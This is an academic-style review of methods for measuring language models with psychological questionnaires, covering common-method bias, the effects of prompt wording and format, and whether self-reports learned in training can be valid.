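Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave 41 models the same items eight months after an earlier study had used them. Scores on two 24-item scales correlated at 0.93 between the two studies. Single items correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.53 for items repeated within the earlier study, so answers changed no more over eight months than when the items were repeated straight away. This is good evidence of reliability, but a stable response habit would produce the same result.

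When the respondents are people, a stronger remedy is to get the two scores from different sources. An employee can report how satisfied she is and her manager can report how well she works, so that her mood and vanity affect only one of the scores. Similarly, a second model can rate the first model's transcripts, but the two may share training data and an idea of what a good assistant is like. Their errors could then correlate, and μ would not be zero. Counting something in the first model's output, such as the number of words in its replies, avoids this problem, but only a few traits can be measured this way.

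Researchers can also change the response format between questionnaires. Podsakoff and colleagues report that the correlation between helpful behaviour at work and performance ratings was 39% larger in studies that used the same number of scale points for both. The evidence on other format changes, such as asking about frequency instead of agreement, is mixed. With a model, changing the number of points can disrupt a preference for one digit, but a tendency to agree or to give the flattering answer would carry over to the new scale.

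### Tests on the collected data

Harman's single-factor test is the most common statistical check. The researcher puts all the items into one factor analysis and measures how much variance the first factor explains. By convention, if it explains less than half, common-method bias is not considered a serious problem.

The test can produce both false negatives and false positives. If all k scores correlate equally at r, the first component explains [1 + (k − 1)·r]/k of the variance. Ten scales that measure unrelated traits but share 40% method variance pass, with a first component of 46%, even though all 45 of their correlations are spurious. Five scales with no method variance, whose traits correlate at 0.60, fail with a first component of 68%.

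A marker variable is a scale that should have no connection with the traits under study, such as how much someone likes the colour blue. If it still correlates with them, the correlation must come from the method. A common correction is

adjusted r = (r − r_m) / (1 − r_m)

where r_m is the marker's correlation with the other scales. In the earlier example, a marker with 40% method variance would correlate at 0.40 with both scales, and the adjusted correlation would be zero.

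A marker variable works only if it is unrelated to the traits being measured but open to the same method effects. An arithmetic test meets the first condition but not the second, because a model that tends to agree with questionnaire items can still add correctly. Liking blue would be a reasonable marker for a model's willingness to claim preferences, but not for social desirability bias, because hardly anyone thinks better of a respondent who likes blue. Researchers therefore have to identify possible sources of bias in advance and choose a different marker for each.

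Researchers can also correct for common-method bias without a marker variable by using a latent method factor. They fit a model in which each item depends on its own trait and on one factor shared by all items, then remove the shared factor's effect. This factor absorbs whatever the items have in common, including any real connection between the traits. The method also requires the trait part of the model to be correct. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* found that the factors in language models' answers were largely arbitrary and very different from those in people's answers. In that case, the method factor would also absorb errors in the trait model.

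The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959, is better because it requires new data. The researcher measures several traits, each with several methods, and compares the correlations. The table gives the expected correlations for two unrelated traits when each score is 50% trait, 40% method and 10% error.

| Scores compared | Methods independent | Methods correlate at 0.5 |
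|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The top row gives the true trait share when the methods are independent. When they overlap, the scores look more valid than they are, and unrelated traits appear to be related.

Plisiecki and colleagues applied this design to models. They wrote each of their two scales in three forms, one made up mostly of original questionnaire items, one of paraphrases of those items on a seven-point scale, and one of new statements about the same characteristics. Scores for the same scale correlated at 0.84 across forms, while scores for different scales correlated at 0.27. The scores therefore don't depend much on particular sentences. But all three forms were self-reports on numbered scales, answered by the same models, so any response habit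 that doesn't depend on the wording also contributes to the 0.84.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* is the largest study of shared variance in models' self-reports. In it, 50 models answered 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, anxiety, morality, inner speech and wellbeing. The researchers sent each item in a separate request, so the models could not match their answers to earlier ones.

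For each questionnaire, the researchers calculated one summary score per model, weighting the items by the questionnaire's own first factor. They then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 summary scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the second explained 12.0%. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the first component above 0.50 in absolute value. If all the scores had correlated equally with one another, a correlation of 0.46 would have produced a first component that explained the same share of the variance.

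The percentage refers to the questionnaire summaries, not to individual answers. When Plisiecki and colleagues reanalysed 1,308 individual items from the same data, the first component explained 19.2% of the variance. Single answers are noisier, and summarising each questionnaire by its first factor selects the direction in which the models' answers vary together. Both figures are below one half, so neither would indicate a problem under Harman's test. Some summaries are also weak. For example, only two models answered every item of one questionnaire on coping.

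The researchers call the component the Pinocchio dimension because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. To test this, they also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. The typical variance between models on an item was 61% lower than when the prompt named no respondent. A preference for certain digits should appear in both conditions, so it is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement alone.

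However, this comparison does not isolate claims of experience. The ordinary prompt did not say who was answering, so some models may have answered as a person and others as an AI. The items where disagreement fell most included ones about inner speech and mental imagery, but also "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" and "Is curious about many different things". The researchers calculated a new score for each model, giving more weight to items where disagreement fell more. This score correlated at 0.86 with the component, but both scores came from the same answers.

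The human ratings are more independent. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, without seeing the models' answers. The researchers could match 289 of these to the component. Items about inner life correlated more positively with it (r = 0.23), and socially desirable items more negatively (r = −0.39). Both associations remained in a regression on all six ratings, with standardised coefficients of 0.23 for inner life and −0.41 for social desirability. Together, the ratings explained 22.1% of the differences between items.

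So the human ratings support both interpretations, though they support social desirability more strongly. They are less useful for ruling out the alternative that models differ in how they treat statements about bodies, jobs and families. The students also rated the statements for this kind of content, but they hardly agreed with one another (agreement coefficient 0.10, where 1 is perfect), so the regression could not properly control for it.

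### Whether the component is method or substance

The component's apparent meaning depends partly on the direction of the answer scales. Plisiecki and colleagues noticed that several questionnaires number their options from agreement to disagreement. In the questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, 1 means "strongly agree". The original study reports that this questionnaire's item about often feeling lonely for lack of close friends to confide in correlates negatively with the component (−0.63), while "I am confused about how I feel" correlates positively (0.80). But a high number on the loneliness item means disagreement, so models that score high on the component tend to agree with both statements.

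Of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations, two come from that questionnaire and seven from the BIS/BAS, a questionnaire on reactions to threat and reward whose standard response scale runs from "very true" to "very false". If the study kept that order, nine of the ten are also statements that high-scoring models agree with more. A general readiness to agree would then explain much of the list, but it alone would not explain the tenth item, about usually remaining calm, which high-scoring models tend to reject. The analysis of the human ratings used the same correlations with their original signs, so the reversed scales probably weakened its results.

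In their reanalysis, Plisiecki and colleagues split the component in two. Scale A covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and risky ambitions, which developers tend to train assistants to deny. Scale B covers warmth, absorption, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning. In the original data, the dimension behind scale A correlated at 0.89 with a measure of acquiescence. A high correlation is expected because agreeing raised the score on 226 of the dimension's 240 purest items.

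The new scales have four reverse-keyed items out of 24, so two-thirds of any directional bias still enters the score. Plisiecki and colleagues gave them to 206 open-weight models, 183 of which answered enough items to be scored. Scales A and B correlated at 0.36, but the correlation fell to 0.03 after controlling for an acquiescence index based on two pairs of opposite statements. Each scale correlated at roughly 0.6 with acquiescence, and 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, so a shared tendency to agree can account for the entire relationship. Although the index has only four items, the result is a clear case of common-method bias in language models.

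Acquiescence does not fully explain the scores on scale A. Among the 41 models in the earlier round, the lowest-scoring quarter endorsed the scale's distress items at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering for themselves, and at 0.47 when simulating a person. The highest-scoring quarter hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. A general habit of disagreeing would have lowered both answers of the low-scoring models, so these models seem to have learned to deny distress specifically in themselves.

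That learned denial is method variance if the researcher wants to know how anxious models are, because it changes the anxiety score for a reason other than anxiety. But it is the result itself if the researcher wants to know how developers have taught models to describe themselves. Harman's test cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the amount of shared variance, which is the same in both. A researcher measuring anxiety would need other evidence of anxiety to compare with the score.

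### Simulated employees

Common-method variance takes a different form when one model simulates many respondents. Human respondents have different theories about how attitudes go together, whereas the same model's assumptions shape every simulated persona's answers.

When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had models answer as Lithuanian employees, the answers about attitudes to change, engagement and performance were too coherent and varied too little. The researchers warn that such answers make alpha and other measures of internal consistency look better than the human data justify. In the formula above, when the share of random error falls, the combined share of the trait and method parts rises, and either part can raise alpha.

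The excess coherence also affected relationships between questionnaires. In an indirect effect, one variable influences another through a third. The researchers tested seven indirect effects that were absent in the human data, and four were significant in the models' answers. A likely explanation is that a model's answers on every scale reflect the same general impression of a contented or discontented employee, even where people's attitudes, engagement and performance diverge. That would be a method effect, although the false effects alone do not prove this explanation.

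The models reproduced average answers more realistically than the relationships between answers. Changing the job role in a profile moved the models' answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. But a prediction model fitted to the simulated answers did worse on real people than guessing the average (R² = −0.14, compared with 0.28 for a model fitted to human answers). Neither an instruction to avoid bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap between simulated and human data.

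The researchers also generated artificial respondents with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that produces realistic answer frequencies and correlations. It scored 0.82 on an overall measure of similarity to the human data, while the best language model scored 0.81. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the copula was fitted to other employees' answers. Still, a language model is of little use as a substitute sample if a researcher already has enough human data to fit a copula.

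### The favourable case

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a much more positive conclusion in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 13 items about product recommendations on Amazon, covering how useful and easy to use they are and whether the respondent intends to buy from Amazon again. They ran each model 500 times and compared the results with answers from 248 people.

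The models' answers varied too little between ordinary runs, so Li and colleagues started each run with a random question and a random answer from 1 to 7. They then gave the model another random question, along with all the earlier questions and answers, and recorded its most probable answer. They repeated this step until all 13 items had answers.

Li and colleagues concluded that the models generally met the usual criteria for convergent, discriminant, predictive and external validity. GPT-4o had alphas of 0.91 to 0.96, higher than the human values of 0.83 to 0.86, and its items loaded strongly on the intended scales. Only Llama 2 fell short, with an alpha of 0.41 for purchase intention.

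All the evidence from the models comes from the same chains of answers. Each run opens with a random answer, which can lead the model to continue with similar numbers, low after a 2 and high after a 6. There are only 91 possible openings (13 questions × 7 answers), and after that the runs differ only in the order of the questions, so they are not equivalent to 500 respondents with different opinions. The procedure deliberately produces common-method variance, which alpha then counts as reliability.

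The evidence for predictive validity also comes from self-reports. Usefulness and ease of use explained 44.3% of the variance in GPT-4o's purchase intentions and 18.4% in GPT-3.5's, compared with 59.9% in people. But the models stated these intentions in the same run as their other answers, often after seeing their answers on usefulness. Predictive validity ordinarily requires a later outcome, such as actual purchases.

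Li and colleagues tested external validity against outside data by comparing the relationships in the models with those in people. They counted the result as a success because all the relationships were positive and significant. However, usefulness was the stronger predictor of intention in all four models (0.46 against 0.30 for ease of use in GPT-4o), while ease of use was much stronger in people (0.65 against 0.22). A company that relied on the models would focus on improving usefulness, even though ease of use was the stronger predictor in people.

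All 13 items are also keyed in the same direction, so a preference for high or low numbers would look like agreement between items. Sühr and colleagues also fixed the first answer, but their personality inventory includes reverse-keyed items. GPT-4's answers did not properly separate forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, and Llama 2's formed two components instead of five.

The study does support the narrower claim that GPT-4o used the content of the items and could tell questions about usefulness from questions about ease. If it had only repeated the general level of its earlier answers, all 13 items would have correlated about equally. But its items correlated most strongly within each scale, while the three scales correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.62. This result fits the paper's stated interest in psychological reasoning, the ability to understand how people's attitudes fit together.

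The correlations between items are not evidence that any of the models has an attitude to Amazon. A simple check would be to put each item in a fresh context, so that the random opening could not influence later answers. The correlations should then disappear. To test predictive validity, a researcher could let the model act as a shopping agent and see whether it followed the recommendations it had called useful.

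## Effects of wording, answer format and framing

A shared prompt template distorts correlations only if models react to it differently, so researchers vary the template and compare the answers. They have reordered the options, reworded the statements, asked for a different answer format and told the model to answer as someone else. The answers often change, but whether this makes them meaningless, as critics tend to conclude, depends on what the researcher changed.

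Some changes in wording or format barely affect the meaning of a question, such as replacing "is talkative" with "often talks a great deal" or labelling the options with letters instead of numbers. A respondent with a settled answer should give it every time, so getting different answers is evidence against the reliability of the score.

Some changes to a prompt change the question being asked, so a different answer is not a sign of unreliability. If the prompt asks for a typical person's answers instead of the model's own, the model has a different respondent to describe, and answers that stay the same may mean that it ignored the instruction. Without permission to decline, a model may have to use the midpoint of the scale for both "in between" and "this doesn't apply to me".

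It can be hard to tell whether a reworded item keeps its original meaning. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of prompt effects on personality items, lists "has a lot to say" as a variant of "is talkative", but a shy person with strong opinions might agree with only the first.

### Why wording changes people's answers

The psychologist Norbert Schwarz argued in *Self-reports* (1999) that wording, format and context strongly and systematically influence what people report about their behaviour and attitudes. In his account, people often have no ready answer in memory, so they build one from whatever comes to mind, including the previous question. They also treat a questionnaire like a conversation, and take its details as clues to what the researcher wants to know.

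In one well-known experiment, people rated their success in life more favourably on a scale from −5 to 5 than on a scale from 0 to 10. Both scales have eleven points, but a 0 on the second can mean merely a lack of great success, while −5 suggests outright failure. The researchers had changed only the numbers, yet respondents understood a different question. (Critics dispute how large context effects are in ordinary surveys, particularly for life satisfaction.)

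Some sensitivity to format is a sign that a person has understood the questionnaire. A language model might react in the same way, since it has learned from text by people who follow the conventions of questionnaires. It might also react to details that people ignore. To distinguish these reactions, a researcher needs to test the model with some format changes that affect people's answers and some that don't.

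### The first comparison with people

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared nine models' answers to two versions of the same question, using 2,578 question pairs based on Pew Research surveys of Americans. Most of the models were versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and each model answered each version 50 times.

Earlier studies had found that five of the changes affect people's answers. These included replacing "not allowed" with "forbidden", reversing the order of the answers, and adding a "don't know" option. The other three changes were spelling errors that people can read without difficulty, including one that scrambled the inner letters of each word ("pvarite citziens" for "private citizens").

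No model reproduced the human pattern on all five changes, and at least some of the spelling errors significantly shifted every model's answers. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but spelling errors still shifted its answers to the questions used to test three of the five biases. Models trained on human ratings reacted less than their base versions to changes that affect people, and more to spelling errors. Where spelling errors significantly affected both versions, the effect was on average 81% larger in the trained version.

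The spelling results are better evidence of unreliability, because a typo doesn't change the question's meaning. Adding "don't know" or removing the middle option changes the available answers, so a model that reacts differently from people shows only a failure to imitate them. Tjuatja and colleagues also took the human pattern from earlier studies instead of testing their own question pairs on people.

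All nine models are obsolete, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that current models, including ones that reason before answering, can still have extreme preferences for yes or no. The preferred answer differs from model to model, so no single correction will work for all of them.

Later researchers have mainly improved the method. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, routinely presents every rating scale in both directions. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, can reverse or shuffle options and questions, replace words with synonyms, and paraphrase whole items. These methods show how much the recorded answers change, but the change could come from the model or from the rule that converts its reply into a number.

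### One judgment, two possible yeses

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, October 2026) separated these two sources in a study of about 1.1 million replies. In its battery, FAR-6, models give moral judgments about short stories. The eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 sol and Qwen3.8-27B, each judged up to 105 stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and 45 in Korean and French.

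The researchers varied the form of the question, from "Was what Finn did wrong?" to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" Depending on the prompt, the model wrote a free sentence, had to begin with yes or no, or chose a letter that stood for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

Every question came in two wordings, one naming "wrong" (or a similar term) and one naming its opposite. Let q₁ be the share of clear replies that call the act wrong when the question names "wrong", and q₂ the share that call it wrong when the question names "right". The judgment and the wording bias are

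s = (q₁ + q₂)/2

b = (q₁ − q₂)/2

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Was it wrong?" 70% of the time and "no" to "Was it right?" 90% of the time. On average, it judges the act wrong 80% of the time (s = 0.80), and a preference for "no" shifts each rate by 10 percentage points (b = −0.10). Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items on a personality scale similarly make it possible to separate a trait from a tendency to agree or disagree.

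On plain questions, every model leaned towards "no" in every language (b averaged −0.11), whereas Braun had found a consistent lean towards "no" only in English. When models chose between lettered statements, they also slightly favoured the second statement (+0.05) and the statement containing the word used in the question (+0.08). Reversing the order of the options cancels the preference for the second statement but not the one for the repeated word, so a study needs both wordings and both orders.

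Negative questions caused a much larger problem. If a model disapproves of what Elsa did, it can answer "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?" with either "No, I don't agree" or "Yes, I don't agree". Both replies express the same judgment, but a scoring rule that counts every "yes" as agreement records them as opposites. English speakers use both forms, and the conventions differ between languages.

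The models were also inconsistent in how they used "yes" and "no" to answer negative questions. After English questions such as "Do you not agree?", only 22% of their replies on average used "yes" for agreement and "no" for disagreement. After "Don't you think it was wrong?", 99% used "yes" to affirm that it was. It is unclear where the "Don't you agree" questions in Braun's experiment fall between these two results.

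Huang and colleagues therefore scored each of these replies in two ways. They applied a fixed rule to the opening word, and they had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, classify what the whole sentence asserted. They then correlated the resulting scores across stories for each of the 48 combinations of model and language.

| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Opening word and whole sentence, same replies, plain questions | 0.99 |
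| Opening word and whole sentence, same replies, negative questions | 0.67 |
| Whole sentences after negative questions and free sentences from other replies | 0.94 |

The figure of 0.67 comes from comparing two readings of identical text, so the disagreement is entirely due to the scoring. The figure of 0.94 comes from comparing separate replies written under different instructions, which express nearly the same judgments. A researcher who recorded only the opening word would have concluded that negative questions change models' moral views.

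The sentence readings seem trustworthy. When the two readings of a reply to a negative question conflicted, three stronger judging set-ups agreed with the sentence reading in 93% to 96% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5, which classified the replies, was also one of the models tested, but native readers agreed with its classifications on 95.5% of 400 replies.

The figure of 0.94 makes the judgments look more settled than they are. The stories range from harmless acts to serious violations, so any two competent judges would rank them similarly. When the researchers removed the ranking that the models shared, the median correlations between formats that otherwise agreed well were only 0.46 to 0.93. The models' shared judgments are thus more stable across formats than the differences between models.

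Answer format also affected whether a model took a side. About 85% of free-sentence answers contained a clear judgment, compared with 99% of answers that had to begin with yes or no or consist of a letter. Some of the additional judgments presumably came from models that would otherwise have stated conditions or presented both sides.

FAR-6 asks about other people's conduct, and a model may have a firmer view of theft than of whether it worries. But the scoring error can affect any self-report question that contains a negation. If each option is a complete statement ("I often worry", "I rarely worry"), researchers don't have to guess what a "yes" means.

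### A wellbeing scale with added instructions

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) ran a similar test on self-description, using the 42-item Ryff scale of psychological wellbeing. The scale covers autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, personal growth, relations with others, purpose and self-acceptance. The model answered each item in a fresh context, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Totals range from 42 to 294, with higher totals meaning greater wellbeing.

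They then tried five additions to the prompt. Three changed the format of the reply: the model had to put it in a code block, end each sentence with a mathematical symbol, or put a flower emoji after every word. In the fourth, the model first had to rate a dialogue between two people who confess to self-doubt. In the fifth, it had to assume that it disliked cats. The table gives average totals over about 20 runs.

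| Model | No addition | Code block | Symbols | Emoji | Dialogue | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 178 | 204 | 194 | 199 | 199 | 195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 | 191 | 172 | 175 | 202 | 198 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210 | 213 | 194 | – | 253 | 236 |
| Hermes 3 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 161 | 165 | 173 | 183 | 167 | 155 |

The code block gives the clearest evidence of unreliability because it has nothing to do with wellbeing. It raised Opus 4's total score by 26 points, or about 0.6 points per item. Tagliabue and Dung report this as an effect of 5.7 standard deviations. This figure can't be compared with effect sizes from human studies, because the standard deviation is between repeated runs of one model, which differ far less than people do.

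The dialogue and the assumed dislike of cats are weaker evidence. Reading about other people's self-doubt just before judging oneself is the kind of context that Schwarz says affects people. The assumed dislike gives the model a small role to play, though disliking cats should not change anyone's sense of purpose.

A higher total doesn't necessarily mean that a model described itself as happier in any ordinary sense. Half the items are reverse-keyed, so a respondent that gives the same number to all 42 items scores 168, whichever number it chooses. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 scored close to 168 without the extra instructions. Tagliabue and Dung suspect that models trained to express uncertainty favour the middle. The instructions may have made these two models less inclined to pick the neutral 4, but the totals alone can't confirm this.

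They also found that answers within each condition were coherent, and compared the effect to a radio jumping from one clear station to another. They counted a form as coherent if answers varied by less than two points (one standard deviation) on at least four of the six subscales. In most conditions, the models passed this test on nearly every form. Random answers would not have done so, but answering 4 to every question would, so the evidence for several distinct and coherent self-descriptions is thin. Their more cautious conclusion, that the scale doesn't track one stable state of welfare, is well supported for these four models, which have all since been replaced by newer ones.

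The models could add a short explanation to each number, but the analysis mainly used the numbers. A second reading of the kind used in FAR-6 would show whether the self-descriptions in the explanations had changed or only the numbers.

### Items that may not apply

Tagliabue and Dung excluded most of the other models they tried because those models refused up to 80–100% of the items. The results therefore describe models that tended to answer. Refusal also depended on the prompt. With the emoji instruction, Sonnet 3.7 refused too many items for its questionnaires to count, although it answered the same items in every other condition.

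They also rewrote items that assumed the respondent had a human life. For example, "I enjoy personal and mutual conversations with family members and friends" became "I value engaging in mutual and thoughtful exchanges with others". A model can answer the new version more sensibly, but it no longer mentions family, friends or enjoyment. One can value conversations without enjoying them, and human norms for the original item don't apply to the new one.

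If the researcher keeps the original items and requires a numerical answer to each, the distortion is harder to notice. Suppose a ten-item anxiety scale, scored from 1 to 5, has four items about bodily symptoms such as a racing heart or poor sleep. A model that answers 3 to the other six items and 1 to these four, because it has no body, averages 2.2 instead of 3.0 and so appears calmer. If the four items were reverse-keyed ("I sleep well"), the same answers would be scored as 5 and the average would rise to 3.8. The score doesn't show whether the model was denying a symptom or had no body in which the symptom could occur.

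Sha and colleagues tested nine models in Chinese and English, and tried to preserve this information by recording unanswered items as "not applicable" (NA) and analysing them alongside the scores. The items with the most NAs mostly required a social or emotional life. Extraversion and emotional stability had many NAs, as did two scales from a moral questionnaire, loyalty (26.67% of answers missing) and purity (21.67%).

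Inapplicable content can't fully explain the unanswered items. Kimi-K2 left 34.06% of items unanswered in English but only 6.45% in Chinese, even though items that assume a body are equally inapplicable in both languages. Learned habits of refusal, or differences in how each language version phrased the rules, must also contribute.

The model was also not entirely free to answer "does not apply", because the software repeated the item after that reply. A better procedure would accept this answer the first time, record refusals and formatting errors separately, and report scores only for scales with enough answered items. Sha and colleagues calculated a scale score even when only one item had a valid answer.

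In one study, researchers gave language models the same questionnaires twice, using two prompts of similar meaning. Answers to a moral questionnaire changed most, while a personality inventory had the largest change in missing answers. But the researchers used the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in June, so updates to the models may account for some of the difference.

### Crossing the variations

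Most of these studies change one feature at a time, which can miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, a model might handle reversed options well when they are labelled with numbers but badly when they are labelled with letters. A crossed design avoids this problem by combining every version of each feature with every version of the others. *The Unsampled Truth* varies four parts of the prompt, including the wording of the item and the symbols for the options, in five versions each, which gives 625 prompts for one item.

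The researcher then divides the variance in the answers among its sources. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) does so for models that rate patients, with five crossed factors and hence 31 separate effects. Its formulas also work when the models themselves are the respondents. The reliability of a ranking of models is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_δ)

where σ²_m is the variance between models and σ²_δ is the error variance. The error consists of every interaction that involves the model, each divided by the number of versions over which the researcher averages. An interaction between model and wording, for example, means that rewording an item raises some models' scores and lowers others'. A change that raises all scores equally doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters when the researcher wants to know whether a model's wellbeing is high or low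 in absolute terms. A second coefficient, Φ, counts such shifts as error too.

The table applies the ranking formula to invented figures. The researcher uses either a single prompt or all 40 combinations of five wordings, two option orders, two answer formats and two framings. The last column uses only the 20 combinations with one framing, such as "answer as yourself".

| Source of variance | One prompt | All 40 prompts | 20 prompts, one framing |
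|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model × framing | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 (not error) |
| Model × format | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Model × option order | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Model × wording | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Residual | 0.11 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| **Reliability** | **0.30** | **0.51** | **0.89** |

One prompt gives a poor ranking of the models, and averaging over wordings, orders and formats removes most of the error they cause. The models' answers are the same in both columns, but reliability rises from 0.51 to 0.89 in the last one because the researcher treats each framing as a different question, so differences between models within the chosen framing count as real. A study can therefore report low or high reliability from the same data, depending on how the researcher chooses to treat framing, and the data can't show which choice is right.

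Even for features whose effects are plainly error, the result covers only the versions that the researcher tried. Applying it more widely assumes that those versions are representative. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by treating its three kinds of prompt as a sample from all the commonly used ones. Five paraphrases written by one person may be more alike than the wordings that other researchers would choose, in which case the study will underestimate the variance due to wording.

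### Which framing to use

Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that the prompt helps to create a model's answer, and that the model contains no fixed answer for a correct framing to reveal. Her evidence includes Google's PaLM, which in 2022 responded differently to "How important is religion in your life?" and "How unimportant is religion in your life?" She therefore averages over sets of paraphrases and reports a distribution instead of a single answer.

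That is good practice, but the general claim goes further than the evidence. An old model's sensitivity to the word "unimportant" does not show that questionnaires can never find anything stable, and the judgments in FAR-6 stayed much the same across several ways of asking. The claim is more plausible for questions about feelings, where the models have less to be consistent about. A question may also change the state it is meant to measure, and only measurements inside the model could reveal this.

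The purpose of a study sometimes determines which instructions to give the model. A company that wants to know how its assistant presents itself to customers should use the instructions that the assistant will have in service. Researchers studying how well a model imitates survey respondents should tell the model which respondent to imitate. The purpose doesn't determine the instructions when the questions are about a model's own wellbeing. Tagliabue and Dung told models to answer as themselves, and not according to what an AI "should" or "would" say. Leaving this instruction out makes the stock description of an assistant more likely, but including it may only produce a different description that the model has also learned.

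## Answers learned in training

Every answer a language model gives to a questionnaire comes from its training in some way, so calling an answer "only learned" is a weak objection. The answer's validity depends on what the model learned. Different kinds of training can produce the same numerical answer, and most would produce it whether or not it is true.

### Four routes to the same answer

Suppose a model rates "I stay calm when people criticise me" at 5, the highest option. It may have learned that answer from text about questionnaires. Personality inventories are on the web, along with their scoring keys and articles about what the scores mean. A model can learn from these how a well-adjusted person would answer, and give the same answers.

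The answer could also come from general knowledge of how people describe AI assistants. Product pages, news stories and published chats often portray assistants as patient, so 5 is a sensible guess for any assistant.

A model may describe itself in a certain way because its developer rewarded that description in post-training. If raters prefer "criticism doesn't bother me" to "criticism upsets me", the model learns to give the first reply when asked about criticism, even if its behaviour towards critics stays the same.

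Finally, post-training may have changed the model's disposition itself. If the developer rewarded measured replies to angry users, the model now gives such replies, and its self-rating of 5 is accurate.

Only this last kind of training makes the answer true. With the other kinds, the answer may happen to be true, for instance when a developer rewards the model both for describing itself as calm and for behaving calmly. But the answer would stay the same if the behaviour changed, as with respondent B in the ten-item example.

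### Two models with identical answers

Suppose two hypothetical models answer the 42-item Ryff wellbeing scale identically, with the same probability for each option on each item. A developer trained the first, the rehearsed model, on the answers. Nobody trained the second, the tracking model, on anything like the scale, but it has an internal state that can get better or worse, and its answers follow that state. Nobody knows whether any real model has such a state, but the example only requires that one could.

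No consistency or carelessness index can distinguish the two models, because each index is a function f of the answers x and sometimes of a comparison sample S. If x₁ = x₂, then f(x₁, S) = f(x₂, S). The longest run, the even-odd correlation, the Mahalanobis distance and the estimated directional bias are therefore the same for both models. Repeating the questionnaire doesn't help, because the two models also have the same answer probabilities.

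Training can affect answers to items far beyond those it included, so replacing the 42 sentences that the model rehearsed with new items may not help. Wu and colleagues trained models on short remarks about everyday events and then gave them an inventory with different wording. For one model, they ranked the items by how much more closely the trained answer resembled the training text than the other answers did. Even in the third of items where this difference was smallest, the model chose the trained answer more often, by 15 percentage points. Training a model on a few hundred contented remarks might therefore produce contented answers to wellbeing items that the training never included.

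The researcher could also give the scale after an abusive conversation. The tracking model's score would fall if abuse worsened its state. But the rehearsed model has learned from text how people feel after abuse, so its score could fall too. To tell the models apart this way, the researcher would have to change a model's state without leaving any clue in the conversation.

If developers train models to describe themselves as content, a contented answer is weak evidence that a model is in a good state. For example, 95% of models in a good state might give that answer, along with 90% of models in a bad state or with no state at all. A researcher who initially puts the probability of a good state at 50% should then raise it only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51%, after a contented answer. A discontented answer should lower it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or 33%. An answer that goes against the training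 is therefore more informative, though it could still be an accident of training.

The blogger sphelps, in *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, calls models' reports of consciousness nearly content-free, partly because the training text includes most of the philosophy of mind. This implies that the two percentages are almost equal, which is plausible for consciousness, which people have written about at length, but less so for an obscure habit that nobody has described or rewarded.

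### Coached test-takers

The closest human case is a coached test-taker, such as a parent in a custody dispute whose lawyer has told her which answers look healthy. Like a model that learned its answers in training, she can give coherent answers that depend on the content of each item.

The comparison fails because training changes the weights that produce all of a model's answers, so there may be no uncoached answer for it to hold back. The parent still has her own memories and knows that she would answer a friend differently, and a psychologist can promise her confidentiality or ask her sister. In the study by Okada and colleagues, the instruction to make a good impression is closer to coaching, because it is in the prompt and the researcher can delete it.

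Psychologists can also compare coached people with similar people who had no coaching. For an assistant, the obvious comparison is with the same model before post-training, but that model has no settled character as an assistant and often doesn't give a usable answer.

Learned answers are in one respect easier to study in a model than in a person, because the developer has the training data and usually some earlier versions of the model. A psychologist rarely gets a transcript of what a lawyer told the person being tested.

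### Recognising a personality test

An early experiment showed that models can give more flattering answers when they have enough information to recognise a personality test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave eight models a 100-item inventory of five traits. They varied the number of items in each prompt from 1 to 20 and started a new context for each batch. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

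| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

All five scores moved in the direction that people generally consider desirable, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Between 1 item and 10, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Internal consistency was good, with an alpha above 0.8 on each trait, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

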